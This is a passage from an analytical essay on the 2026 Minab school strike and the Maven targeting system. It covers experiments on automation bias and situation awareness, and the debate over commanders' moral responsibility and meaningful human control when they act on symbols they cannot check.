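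This failure is the easiest of the three to fix on a screen. The display could show a short list of checks for each target, with the date and result of each, and mark any that nobody had run. An entry reading "Comparison with earlier images: not done" would have corrected the belief that Maven was handling that comparison, though it would not have revealed the school.

### Whether people or software caused the strike

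Albergotti's sources, mainly former military officials, blamed the thousands of people who compile target lists. They said the base would have been on a list the United States had built over decades. Analysts missed the changes in the images, and either overlooked public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. In March, officials had also told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error.

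Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because a closer look at the images or an internet search could have exposed it. He is probably right about the internet search, since the school had been online for years. His argument about the images is weaker. In Pentagon data from 2024, cited by Air Force Times, Maven recognised objects with about 60 per cent accuracy, against 84 per cent for human analysts. That data is old and concerns objects such as vehicles, not a building's change of use, but it does show that the available software could be worse than people at reading images.

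The later reporting supports Albergotti's account of where the wrong label came from, but it does not support treating the software as irrelevant. The site was entered into Maven with its old label, and Maven included it among the targets recommended for the first day. Staff had previously needed hours to prepare a list of proposed targets, but Maven cut much of that work to minutes. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Defense One (2026) concludes that Maven let targeting move faster than people could validate each step.

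If software saves commanders five hours in assembling a target list, they can use that time to verify the targets. Before this war, they apparently used it to add targets and start earlier. The Pentagon had also cut the staff who might have used the time for verification. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from it reviewed the school. A review would have mapped the civilians around the target, though the officials could not say whether it would have raised doubts about this site.

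People wrote the label, failed to correct it and approved the strike. Maven made it easier to use many labels at once, and some of its users thought it had checked them. AI was therefore involved in the strike, but it is misleading to say that an AI chose to attack a school.

### What has changed since the strike

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to the system, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarises another Bloomberg report. Maven can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the system had already caught some anomalies. Central Command also uses more public information about civilian activity, and has strengthened its procedures for updating information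 on planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

These changes add a check that some staff had wrongly believed was already in place. Nobody has published how many wrong labels it finds or misses, so it is too early to know how far planners should trust it. Planners could also look less carefully for errors themselves because the check catches some of them.

Maven still cannot correct the authoritative databases. If it flags a building that MIDB lists as a naval facility, a person has to change the record there, or the next planner who uses the database will get the same label. In June the Pentagon also announced an effort to use AI agents for checks such as comparing targets with public maps, but the long-delayed move from MIDB to MARS was still unfinished.

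The investigators submitted their report in April, and Central Command has held it since. A US official told CNN that the delay was due to failures that went back years and needed further examination. CNN's sources said that after the strike, commanders never ordered the usual detailed review of the imagery and intelligence, but the official said the investigation had replaced that review. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, has testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack, but the United States has not formally accepted responsibility.

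In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that officials intended to release the report after the elections at the earliest. Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress would force its release. On 22 November, almost three weeks after the vote, 72news.ru (2026), citing The Atlantic, reported that the Pentagon had still not said what caused the strike.

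## What experiments show about situation awareness under automation

Some Central Command staff thought Maven was checking its labels for them, and the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to question a label but trusted it. We can't tell from such cases how often operators trust automation this way, because investigators mostly study the cases that went wrong. In an experiment, researchers can give people the same task with different amounts of automation and choose when the automation fails.

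### Three levels of awareness

Most of these experiments measure situation awareness, which the engineer Mica Endsley divided into three levels in 1988. Level 1 is perceiving what is present, level 2 is understanding what it means for the person's goals, and level 3 is projecting what will happen next. At level 1, an air-defence officer notices an aircraft 20 nautical miles away at 10,000 feet. At level 2, the officer understands that it is an airliner climbing along its route, and at level 3, the officer expects it to pass overhead in about three minutes.

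A person can perceive information (level 1) without understanding it (level 2). Slides from Endsley's company, SA Technologies, give the example of an Airbus A320 that crashed while approaching Strasbourg in 1992. The crew may have set a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute when they wanted an angle of 3.3 degrees. At a typical approach speed of 140 knots, 3.3 degrees is about 820 feet per minute, so the aircraft would have descended about four times as fast as intended. A pilot who read the digits correctly but took them for an angle would have perceived the setting without understanding it.

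Level 2 also fails when an operator reads a symbol correctly without knowing the evidence for it. The operator sees a red air symbol and knows that it means "hostile", but does not know that the label is based on one doubtful IFF reply. If the aircraft is an airliner, the operator misunderstands the situation (level 2) and then expects an attack that will not come (level 3). Strictly speaking, level 1 has failed too, even though the operator read the display correctly, because Endsley's definition concerns the world rather than the screen.

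If the labels are right, an operator who accepts every one has an accurate picture of the sky, and situation awareness does not fail at any level. The operator still could not say what evidence supports that picture. Situation awareness therefore differs from the ability to recover a symbol's meaning, and an experiment can measure one without measuring the other.

### Stopping the simulation to ask questions

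Endsley measures situation awareness with the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The experimenter stops a simulation at moments the participants cannot predict, blanks the screens and asks questions about the situation. The experimenter might ask an air-defence crew for an aircraft's altitude (level 1), which aircraft are threats (level 2) and which will come within missile range in the next two minutes (level 3). The experimenter compares the answers with the true state of the simulation, then resumes it. After several stops, each participant has a score for each level.

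An operator can score well by memorising the display if few or none of the simulation's labels are false. Suppose one of forty aircraft is mislabelled, and the experimenter asks for the identity of ten chosen at random. An operator who has memorised the display has a 75 per cent chance of a perfect score, because the mislabelled aircraft is among the ten only a quarter of the time. If asked about all forty, this operator would score 97.5 per cent. To find out whether operators can recover the meaning behind the symbols, the experimenter would have to plant more errors or ask what evidence supports a label and how old that evidence is.

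SAGAT also tests what people remember, and a skilled operator may sensibly leave an altitude on the screen instead of memorising it. It also requires stopping the action, which is impossible in a real operation. In *Physiological measurement of situation awareness*, Festa, Kim and colleagues (2025), including Endsley, tested whether brain measurements could assess awareness without the interruption. They recorded electrical activity in 29 people and blood oxygenation in 24, with 18 people in both groups, while the participants performed a complex task and monitored automation. A brain signal that tracked awareness would still not show what the person was aware of, so it could not replace a question about a particular symbol.

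### Out of the loop

People who supervise a machine often struggle to take over when it fails, which psychologists call the out-of-the-loop problem. This may happen because they lose their manual skills, stop watching closely, or receive less feedback than when they controlled the task. They may also process information more passively because they no longer have to use it to make decisions.

Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, tried to separate these causes. They gave participants a navigation task and an expert system to help, a program that reasons from rules supplied by specialists. Their control ranged from doing the task themselves, through approving or vetoing the system's choices, to leaving everything to the system. Then the system failed, and the participants had to continue alone.

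Participants with lower situation awareness took longer to make decisions after the automation failed. People who had kept some control over the choices lost less situation awareness, and Endsley and Kiris concluded that passive processing was the most likely cause of the loss. Endsley later explained that automation had mainly reduced level 2 awareness. People who had left the work to the system still perceived the basic data about as well as others did, but understood less of what it meant.

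This is the closest experimental parallel to an operator who can read every symbol but has lost track of the situation. But the participants were probably students and had only one task. The failure was also obvious, because the system stopped working. A false label is harder to deal with because the system keeps working and nobody tells the operator to take over.

### Degrees of automation

To compare experiments, researchers need a way to say that one system is more automated than another. In 2000 the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens and the engineer Thomas Sheridan proposed four stages at which a machine can take over work from a person. The table applies them to air defence.

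| Stage | What the machine does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | Filters what the sensors pick up | Radar software discards weak echoes |
| Information analysis | Combines data into an assessment | Software labels a track as a missile |
| Action selection | Recommends or chooses a response | Software proposes which track to engage |
| Action implementation | Carries out the response | Patriot in automatic mode launches an interceptor |

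Within each stage, the machine can have more or less authority. It may list options, recommend one, or act unless a person objects. A system has a higher degree of automation if it takes over later stages or has more authority within a stage. This definition ranks systems but does not measure how far apart they are, and some pairs of systems cannot be ranked. For example, it does not settle whether a machine that analyses everything but recommends nothing is more automated than one that does a little analysis and makes a few recommendations.

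A label can work as a recommendation. When the Patriot software labelled the Tornado an anti-radiation missile, it was formally analysing information, but the crew's training had linked that label to firing quickly, so for them it was close to an instruction to fire. The stage at which a person takes over from the machine therefore depends on the crew's drills as well as the software.

### When the advice is wrong

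Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output without enough checking, or to miss what the automation fails to report. In an operations room, an operator might accept a missile label on an airliner, or miss a real missile because the system gave no warning. Some researchers use the term only for the first error and call the second complacency. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues compared the two errors when an automated aid first failed, after participants had seen it work correctly many times.

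In 1990, William Crocoll and Bruce Coury studied the effect of wrong advice on people identifying aircraft. One group received status information about each aircraft, another received a recommended identification, a third received both, and a control group received no help. When the aid was right, all three aided groups did better than the control group and about equally well. When it was wrong, accuracy fell more for people given only a recommendation than for people given only status information. People with status information still have to work out the answer, so they have a chance to notice that something doesn't fit.

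In 2007, Ericka Rovira, Kathleen McGarry and Parasuraman tested four aids in a simulated command task. Eighteen participants had to match enemy targets with friendly units that could attack them. An information aid displayed the relevant data, while three decision aids showed a ranked list of all the options, the best three, or only the best one. The aids were right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time.

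Correct advice made people faster. When the aids were right 80 per cent of the time, wrong advice reduced accuracy more with any of the three decision aids than with the information aid. This suggests that people relied more on aids that had usually been right. The ranked list did not prevent this larger drop in accuracy, even though it showed every alternative, which is a reason to doubt that operators will check other options just because they are on the screen.

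A simple calculation shows why decision aids can still be worth having. Let r be the share of cases in which the aid is right. With invented numbers, suppose people using an information aid decide correctly 90 per cent of the time when it is right and 70 per cent when it is wrong. With a decision aid the figures are 96 and 40 per cent. Overall accuracy is then

information aid: 0.90r + 0.70(1 − r)

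decision aid: 0.96r + 0.40(1 − r).

The decision aid gives better overall accuracy than the information aid whenever the aid is right more than 83 per cent of the time. If the aid is right 95 per cent of the time, people using the decision aid are correct in 93 per cent of cases and people using the information aid in 89 per cent. A navy that looked only at average accuracy would choose the decision aid, although its operators would catch far fewer of the aid's mistakes. Average accuracy is the wrong basis for the choice if one of those mistakes could destroy an airliner.

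### Combining eighteen experiments

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They tested the lumberjack effect, which Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues later summarized in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* as "the higher the trees are, the harder they fall". More automation should help while it works but cause a steeper drop in performance when it fails.

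The experiments had used such different tasks and scores that the researchers reduced each result to a ranking. They ranked the conditions in an experiment by degree of automation and again by performance, counting two conditions as tied if the difference between them was not statistically significant. Then they calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings. If no two conditions have the same degree of automation, the formula is

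τ = (A − B) / √(N × M),

where N is the number of pairs of conditions, M is the number of pairs whose results differed, A is the number of those in which more automation went with the higher score, and B the number in which it went with the lower one. Suppose an experiment has three degrees of automation and only the highest stands out, with better performance than the other two. Then N is 3, M and A are 2, B is 0, and τ is 2/√6, or 0.82.

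| Measure | Experiments | Average τ with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

There is good evidence that automation helps while it works, but the evidence for its costs is weaker, particularly for situation awareness. Five experiments found that awareness fell with more automation, four found no relation and two found that it rose. One of those two, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999), explored intermediate levels of automation as a way to keep operators involved.

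The researchers reported the drop in awareness as significant, but they used a one-tailed test, which can detect an effect only in the expected direction. Because the results fell on both sides of zero, a two-tailed test would be more cautious, and it would give a p-value of about 0.10, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

The rankings also leave out the size of each effect. An experiment with two conditions scores −1 whether the more automated group did slightly worse or failed completely, as long as the difference was significant. The meta-analysis can therefore show that performance tends to drop, but not how far it would drop for an air-defence crew.

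Its best-known finding concerns what happens when automation goes from analysing information to selecting an action. In the six experiments that included this change, the correlation between the degree of automation and performance after a breakdown was −0.90, compared with −0.34 across all the experiments. Onnasch and her colleagues concluded that people who still choose actions themselves keep a better grasp of the situation, and advised designers worried about breakdowns to keep people involved in decisions.

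That advice fits the results from Crocoll and Coury and from Rovira's team, but the −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks, because only two of the six experiments had measured performance after a breakdown. Their correlations were −0.82 and −1. The boundary may well be real, but the same Berlin group ran both experiments, and two of its members also worked on the meta-analysis.

### Professional plant operators

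Greg Jamieson, an engineer at the University of Toronto, and Gyrd Skraaning, of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, think the lumberjack effect may not apply to complex work. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they pointed out that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students. Three of those four measured situation awareness, and none found that it fell with more automation.

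In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning reported an experiment in which licensed crews carried out realistic procedures in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. The crews used a computerised procedure system at four levels of automation, from manual to highly automated. Situation awareness rose with automation, and the expected effects on workload and on performance during failures did not appear.

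Wickens, Onnasch and two colleagues raised several objections. The most serious is that the procedure system never failed. Instead, a valve in the simulated plant failed, and a more automated procedure system might well help a crew deal with that. The equivalent in an operations room would be an aircraft behaving unexpectedly while its label was correct. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether crews notice a false label, which is an error in the aid itself.

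The measure of awareness is also open to question, because operators had to say which plant readings were important at a given moment, not what the readings were. Wickens and colleagues argued that a person could know that a valve mattered without knowing whether it was open. In their slides *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) defended the measure, arguing that it had responded as expected to changes in other simulator experiments. That shows it measures something real, but not that it measures the same thing as SAGAT.

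The increase in awareness was only just significant (p = 0.05), so the best evidence against the lumberjack effect on awareness is about as fragile as the best evidence for it. The crews' own ratings of out-of-the-loop problems, however, got significantly worse with more automation. Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings less weight because the crews' measured performance had not declined. But only eight crews took part. In a simple within-crew comparison of that size, a difference would have to exceed one standard deviation to have an 80 per cent chance of reaching significance, so the study could easily have missed a moderate drop in performance.

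Jamieson and Skraaning also reanalysed older simulator studies. In one from 2002, automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no effect on awareness, workload or performance during failures. The statistics suggest that it had only about six participants, most of them engineers rather than licensed operators, and they did not have to use the procedure system.

A 2009 study tested much heavier automation, which took the plant from a cold start to 50 per cent power while operators stepped in when systems failed. The researchers used performance data, recordings, interviews and the judgement of an expert, who pressed a button whenever a crew seemed to lose track, to identify when crews had fallen out of the loop. They found 17 probable cases, and 127 in which the crew was in the loop. After specialists had examined the 17, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected drop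 in performance had not occurred. This is better evidence than the procedure experiments because these operators were supervising a machine that did most of the work. But the study did not compare this with lighter automation, so it cannot show how the same crews would have done with more control.

Other studies of professionals or professional tasks do not settle the question. *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance* (Rovira and Parasuraman, 2007) found that controllers with reliable automation detected conflicts between aircraft better and sooner than controllers working manually, but that performance dropped significantly when the automation was imperfect. An earlier simulator study by Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder found a similar trade-off among airline pilots. In a study of nuclear emergency procedures, Tao (2021) found that a high level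 of automation improved performance and reduced workload but reduced situation awareness, the opposite of Jamieson and Skraaning's result.

The disagreement may come partly from grouping two kinds of failure together. The pilots and controllers had aids that gave them poor information, while the crews in the 2020 study had a working aid but a malfunctioning plant. A false or outdated label is a failure of the first kind, and for such failures the evidence from professionals mostly agrees with that from students. It is much less clear that automation generally reduces professionals' situation awareness.

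### Whether situation awareness explains anything

In *Human factors and folk models* (2004), Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel, who research safety and human error, criticized the concept of situation awareness itself. They compared terms such as "situation awareness" and "complacency" to folk psychology. They argued that these terms replace one broad label with another instead of breaking a problem into measurable parts, and that explanations based on them are almost impossible to disprove.

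The Vincennes case illustrates their concern. Saying that Captain Rogers fired because he had lost situation awareness would be circular, since the evidence for the loss is that he thought a climbing airliner was diving, which is the mistake to be explained. It is more useful to know that the large screens did not show altitude and that somebody may have read out a range as if it were an altitude, because each of these claims is specific enough to suggest a fix.

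Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 that a large body of experiments supported the concept of situation awareness, and that researchers could measure it through behaviour, physiology and people's own ratings and distinguish it from performance. SAGAT supports their case, because the experimenter can ask the questions before the automation fails and then see whether the scores predict who copes. Endsley and Kiris's account could have been disproved, because they might have found no link between awareness and recovery.

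Researchers have not always measured situation awareness separately from performance. The 2014 meta-analysis counted some errors, such as following wrong advice, as indirect evidence of poor situation awareness. If a study measures awareness by whether people followed bad advice, poor awareness cannot explain why they followed it. Dekker and Hollnagel's objection applies to those measures but not to a well-designed set of SAGAT questions.

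Both sides in the nuclear dispute accepted the concept of situation awareness, but one wanted to test whether operators knew the current readings, and the other had tested whether they knew which readings mattered. Operators can improve at one of these while getting worse at the other. An air-defence crew with an automated display might know which tracks to worry about but not how the software identified them. A single awareness score would hide this difference, so it is better to report which questions people could answer than whether they "had" situation awareness.

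*Broken components versus broken systems*, a commentary on a later article by Dekker, proposes that systems, rather than people, lose situation awareness. This fits the Minab strike better than scoring each planner individually. Testing planners one at a time would show that they were wrong about the building, but not that an analyst elsewhere in the organisation had noticed the change. The dispute continues, with Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) returning to the foundations of the field in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, twenty years after their first paper.

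### From students to an operations room

Onnasch and her colleagues found no sign that experts differed from students in the trade-off between performance in routine work and performance when automation fails. But they had so few experiments on experts that they could have missed a large difference. Jamieson and Skraaning argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so laboratory results may not transfer to them at all.

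They also doubt that "degree of automation" means much outside the laboratory. When they tried to check how specialists had classified six realistic plant scenarios, they could justify almost any classification by choosing a different calculation. They cite a report for the US aviation regulator that describes a similar problem in cockpits. Several airlines had told pilots to follow a fixed hierarchy of automation levels, then dropped it because pilots switch the autopilot, automatic throttle and other functions on and off in many combinations. An operations room has the same problem, since one console may be on automatic while the next is on manual.

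Using trained participants does not make an experiment realistic if the task is outside their expertise. One of the four exceptions in the meta-analysis used military personnel, but they were novices at the task they were given. The American nuclear regulator, the NRC, collects data from both novices and licensed operators because each group has weaknesses. Licensed operators know the work but are scarce. Novices lack that knowledge, but researchers can recruit enough of them to detect a moderate effect.

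Automation also fails far too often in laboratory experiments. An aid that is right 80 per cent of the time makes 20 mistakes in 100 trials, so people soon learn that it can be wrong. If a military system mislabels one track in 1,000, a crew that handles 500 tracks has a 61 per cent chance of never seeing a mistake (0.999 to the power of 500). Crews with that experience would probably check less than the students did, but their training, their colleagues and a strong reason to avoid killing the wrong people might make them check more. The experiments cannot show which influence is stronger.

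Student experiments are therefore good evidence that wrong advice can mislead people who would have done better without it, and reasonable evidence that recommendations make this worse. However, their error rates, such as one from eighteen people matching targets on a screen, are poor evidence of how often a trained warship crew would accept a false label.

It is even less certain whether the pattern holds for current AI. The experiments behind the lumberjack effect used expert systems, automated procedures and simple decision aids, not language models that summarise evidence in fluent prose. The newer studies neither confirm nor refute the pattern for AI decision support in a real command post. Festa's team tested ways to measure awareness, not whether people follow bad advice. US Army researchers had 24 qualified aviators test an aid that adapts to a pilot's workload, but on a general-purpose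 set of laboratory tasks.

There is good reason to expect the problem to persist, because Maven both analyses intelligence and proposes a response. In the older experiments, a wrong aid did the most harm when it went beyond analysis to proposing a response. However, an AI system might reduce that harm by pointing out conflicts in the evidence that a busy planner would miss.

Researchers could test this by hiding a few outdated labels in a planning exercise for trained staff. Some teams would receive only the intelligence, and others would also receive a recommended target list. The researchers would then count how many outdated labels each team found before approving a strike.

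## Whether a commander who cannot check the symbols is still responsible

Experiments can measure how many outdated labels a planning team misses, but not whether the team is to blame. The team may have a good excuse if the display gave them no way to discover that a label was wrong. Hew goes further and argues that such a display can undermine a commander's moral agency, meaning the capacity to deserve praise or blame for an action.

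### Two conditions

Hew takes this definition of a moral agent from what philosophers call the standard view, without claiming it is correct. He then sets two conditions for a commander who works from symbols. The commander must process information at the level of meaning and be able to find out whether the symbols are true.

The argument for the meaning condition has four steps:

1. The man in Searle's Chinese room, considered as a computer running a program, lacks a mind.
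2. A commander who handles military symbols purely by rules about their form is in the same position.
3. Moral agency requires more than having a mind.
4. So a commander in that position is not a moral agent, and a system that puts a commander there undermines moral agency.

Hew supports this by arguing that if mindlessly turning inputs into outputs were enough for moral agency, a mousetrap, a thermostat and the valve that fills a toilet tank would be moral agents too, which is absurd.

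The truth condition needs a different argument, because the commander in this case understands everything on the screen. Hew does not set the argument out in steps, but his discussion suggests these:

1. People who act in ignorance deserve blame only if they are responsible for being ignorant.
2. They are responsible for it only if they could have taken care to avoid it.
3. A commander who works from symbols can take that care only with some means of checking them.
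4. So if the designers provide no such means, the commander cannot deserve blame for acting on a false symbol.

The truth condition also requires that commanders be able to find out whether the symbols they enter accurately represent what will happen. According to Hawley, the officer near Karbala did not know that his order would fire a missile.

### Aristotle on compulsion and ignorance

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that people earn praise and blame for voluntary actions, and that compulsion and ignorance make an action involuntary. Hew compares the meaning condition with compulsion and the truth condition with ignorance, though he does not claim that Aristotle would have agreed with him.

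Aristotle calls an action compulsory when its cause lies outside the person, who contributes nothing to it, as when the wind carries a man off. Hew treats the rulebook in Searle's room as an outside cause of this kind, since the man in the room moves the cards but wrote none of the rules. The comparison is weak because that man could put the cards down. Aristotle gives a closer case in the same chapter, a crew that throws its cargo overboard in a storm. He considers this more voluntary than not because the sailors choose it at the time, though nobody would want to do it in calm weather. A commander who follows a drill under attack is more like those sailors than like the man in the wind.

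Ignorance fits Hew's purpose better. Aristotle mentions laws that doubled the penalty for drunk offenders because they could have stayed sober. By the same reasoning, Hew says, a commander who can check the sensors but decides not to has chosen to be ignorant and must answer for it. Hew does not discuss a passage that is even closer to the commander's case, in which Aristotle describes a wowho mistakes her son for an enemy and a person who thinks a sharp spear has a button on its point. Each is wrong about one particular person or thing, as the crew of the Vincennes was about the airliner. Aristotle counts such actions as involuntary if the person regrets them afterwards.

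### Testing the premises

The first premise of the meaning argument is too strong. Searle's man does not understand Chinese, but he has a mind and knows that he is following instructions. If someone told him that a few of his cards launch missiles, without saying which, most people would blame him for carrying on, even though he would still understand no Chinese. A commander always has at least this much knowledge, because everyone in an operations room knows that the controls can kill people. The comparison with a mousetrap also fails, because a commander, unlike a mousetrap, can stop and ask what they are doing.

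The truth argument is better, but it shows only that the commander has an excuse, not that the commander has lost moral agency. A nurse who injects the wrong drug from a sealed, mislabelled vial has an excuse for the injection, but she is still a moral agent and can deserve praise or blame for what she does when the patient collapses. Hew could reply that he defines moral agency in relation to a particular action, so losing it means only that the commander is not answerable for that action. This reply works, though it makes his conclusion less dramatic.

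### What the crew knows

Hutchins argued that a team can know things its leader does not. If so, the leader may be able to learn them by asking. Hew's condition does not require the check to be made on a screen, so a good crew could satisfy it even when the display does not.

Someone aboard the Vincennes could, in principle, have asked the right person in time. Before the Minab strike, the commanders had no particular reason to ask about one building, and an analyst's doubts about it had never reached them. The organisation held that knowledge, but the commanders had no practical way to find it.

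Software also makes responsibility harder to divide. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2025), a policy brief, describes the ability to choose and act as distributed between people and machines that work together. People and machines do not share blame in the same way, because it makes no sense to blame a tracking algorithm. If software makes more of the choices, either people will be held responsible for choices they did not make, or nobody will be held responsible for those choices.

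### Understanding in degrees

Hew's meaning condition concerns someone who processes symbols in a "purely syntactic" way, and hardly any commander does. Captain Rogers knew what an F-14 was and what it might do to his ship. Whoever typed 4474 into a keypad best fits Hew's description, but that person was not in command. So the meaning condition does not excuse Rogers, although the truth condition might.

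Hew could fairly answer that agency can be undermined without disappearing, and that a lapse of a few seconds matters if it comes just before a launch. But if understanding comes in degrees, blame should too. An officer who knows that a label is doubtful and fires anyway is more to blame than one who knows only that labels are sometimes wrong. An officer whose instructors said to trust the labels is less to blame than either.

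### Reports that nobody can check

People often act on information they cannot check themselves. A surgeon who relies on a laboratory's report of a patient's blood group is still responsible for the operation. Admiral Crowe defended Rogers's reliance on his subordinates, and a captain could hardly fight a ship otherwise, since nobody in battle can check every report.

Hew's condition requires only that commanders be able to check the symbols, not that they check them every time. Even then, commanders do not usually run the trials that clear a sensor for use. Somebody tells them that the sensor passed, so Hew's condition already depends on testimony.

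The more useful distinction is between good and bad reasons for trusting a source. The surgeon can learn how often the laboratory makes mistakes and can ask it to repeat a test. Patriot crews had less reason to trust their system than they realised, because the Army had not taught them about the errors found in testing. That moves much of the blame for shooting down the Tornado from the crew to the people who knew about the tests.

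A report also becomes less reliable as it passes through more people or machines. If there are five, and each independently passes it on correctly 95 per cent of the time, it arrives intact only 77 per cent of the time (0.95 to the power of 5). A captain can therefore have good reason to trust each person and machine but much less reason to trust the report that reaches him.

### Choosing to rely on the system

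An officer who cannot check a label may still be to blame for relying on it. The passage about drunkenness supports this, because the drunk man is at fault for his earlier choice to drink. According to CNN's sources, senior commanders bypassed warnings about old data before the first strikes on Iran. They may not have been able to see from the target list that one building was a school, but they had chosen to go ahead without checks that could have revealed this.

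People are to blame for an earlier choice only if they had a real alternative and some reason to expect trouble. Officials who keep a system in service after tests have shown that it makes mistakes meet both conditions, while a lieutenant whom the Army assigns to a Patriot console has little choice and little reason to expect trouble.

Talbert and Wolfendale argue that calling civilian deaths from American drone strikes "honest errors" unjustifiably excuses the people involved, and they point to practices within the US military that distort what its members know. Their argument suggests asking, after any such strike, whether someone sincerely believed a false label because of bad luck or because the organisation had made the truth hard to find.

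Hew accepts that responsibility might pass to the people who designed, authorised or built the system, but knows of no established procedure for dividing it. He suggests that each person's share could depend on which parts of the system they can inspect or change, and how often they can intervene. By that measure, the crew that shot down the Tornado would have a small share, because they had about a minute to make one decision, while the people who set the criteria for a missile label presumably had years. The proposal is promising but incomplete, because it ignores what each person had reason to suspect.

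### What necessary conditions can establish

Hew says that his two conditions for moral agency are necessary but perhaps not sufficient, so a commander who meets both might still not be a moral agent. He thinks defining sufficient conditions is intractable for now, and he calls it a gap in ethics that we can deny moral agency but have no way to affirm it. A navy therefore cannot use his argument to certify that a display preserves its captains' responsibility. He adds that he has identified a hazard, and that proving a particular design removes it is a separate matter.

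This modesty does not answer the objections about testimony and earlier choices, because they challenge whether the truth condition is necessary at all. Those objections do not defeat the narrower claim that commanders do not deserve blame for acting on a false symbol if they had good reason to trust it, could not have discovered the mistake, and were not at fault for being in that position. This is an ordinary excuse, and the Chinese Room adds little to it.

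### The cubicle warrior

Hew compares his commander with the "cubicle warrior", the name that the ethicists Lambèr Royakkers and Rinie van Est gave in 2010 to people who control armed robots from behind a screen. They argue that these operators cannot reasonably be held responsible for their decisions. Like Hew, they hold that people are responsible only if they act voluntarily and knowingly, but much of their argument is psychological. They say that distance and game-like controls encourage operators to see the enemy as less than human, which keeps operators from fully grasping what they are doing.

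Royakkers and van Est expected three developments to make this worse. Designers might replace distressing video with abstract images to reduce operators' stress. Weapons might carry software that gives moral advice, and operators could follow it without thinking. Faster operations would leave less time to question a picture that had become too "clean".

Hew agrees with them about operators who see only symbols whose meaning has been suppressed. Many drone operators, however, watch video. In his terms a video camera is an extended human sensor, so these operators may have better evidence about the target than an air-defence captain has. Emotional detachment is a poor excuse, because a person can know what a missile will do and not care. The argument from abstract images is stronger, because replacing video with a symbol removes evidence as well as emotion.

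Alexander (2025), in *Conscientious Centaurs*, considers the opposite possibility, that operators become morally "enmeshed" with autonomous weapons and feel responsible for what the machines do. These feelings don't show who was responsible, because operators might feel guilty about a launch that nobody could have stopped or feel nothing about one that was easy to prevent.

### Meaningful human control

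Many campaigners want a rule that people must keep "meaningful human control" over weapons. Governments have mostly preferred looser wording, which is compared on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website. The United States requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", British policy requires "appropriate human oversight", and NATO asks for "appropriate levels of judgment and care". The wider British framework does refer to meaningful human control, achieved through whatever human involvement suits the context. The word "appropriate" sensibly allows for differences between a missile attack and a planned air strike, but also makes it hard to show that a government has broken its own rule.

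A person can approve each attack without having meaningful control over it. In an article by Mutsaers, the Dutch scholar Tine Molendijk discusses Israel's targeting after the attacks of 7 October 2023. Military personnel said they sometimes had only twenty seconds to check whether a target was the right one. Molendijk says there is no meaningful human control in that case.

Molendijk is probably right about those checks, but the number of seconds alone does not determine whether control is meaningful. Control is meaningful only if the person could have discovered the mistake and stopped the attack. In twenty seconds, an officer could read that nobody had compared a target with recent images, and refuse to approve it. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about three times as long, but could learn little from its own equipment.

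*Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report republished by NDTV, describes targeting doctrine that the US military revised in April 2026. The doctrine keeps commanders responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of attacks, whatever automated tool they use. It also envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

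A military has good reason to keep commanders responsible, since otherwise they could avoid blame by automating more of their work. But a commander who can only watch has no means of exercising that responsibility, and punishing that commander for a mistake resembles strict liability, which holds people liable for harm even when they were not at fault. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) argues that ethical conduct in war requires more than technical compliance, and distinguishes following rules from exercising judgement. Commanders need information to exercise judgement, so the doctrine's rule is fair only if the systems provide it.

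### The legal duty to verify

The law concentrates on what people do before an attack. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it, but the International Committee of the Red Cross considers this duty part of customary law, which also binds states that have not joined the treaty. Britain and several other countries interpret "feasible" as practically possible in the circumstances, including humanitarian and military considerations.

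The duty applies to planners as well as to whoever gives the final order, so investigators of a mistaken strike cannot consider only the last person who approved it. For the crew that shot down the Tornado, a radio call to the neighbouring battery may have been the only feasible check. The people who prepared targets for the first day of the war with Iran had more time, and they had satellite images and software for comparing them. Checking the school therefore seems to have been feasible, although a court would need to know what each person had seen.

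The Protocol also requires attackers to presume, when in doubt, that a school or other normally civilian building is not in military use. This presumption protects a building only if someone suspects that it is a school. In Minab, the old label may have kept anyone from suspecting this, so a display that hides a label's age can also weaken a legal safeguard.

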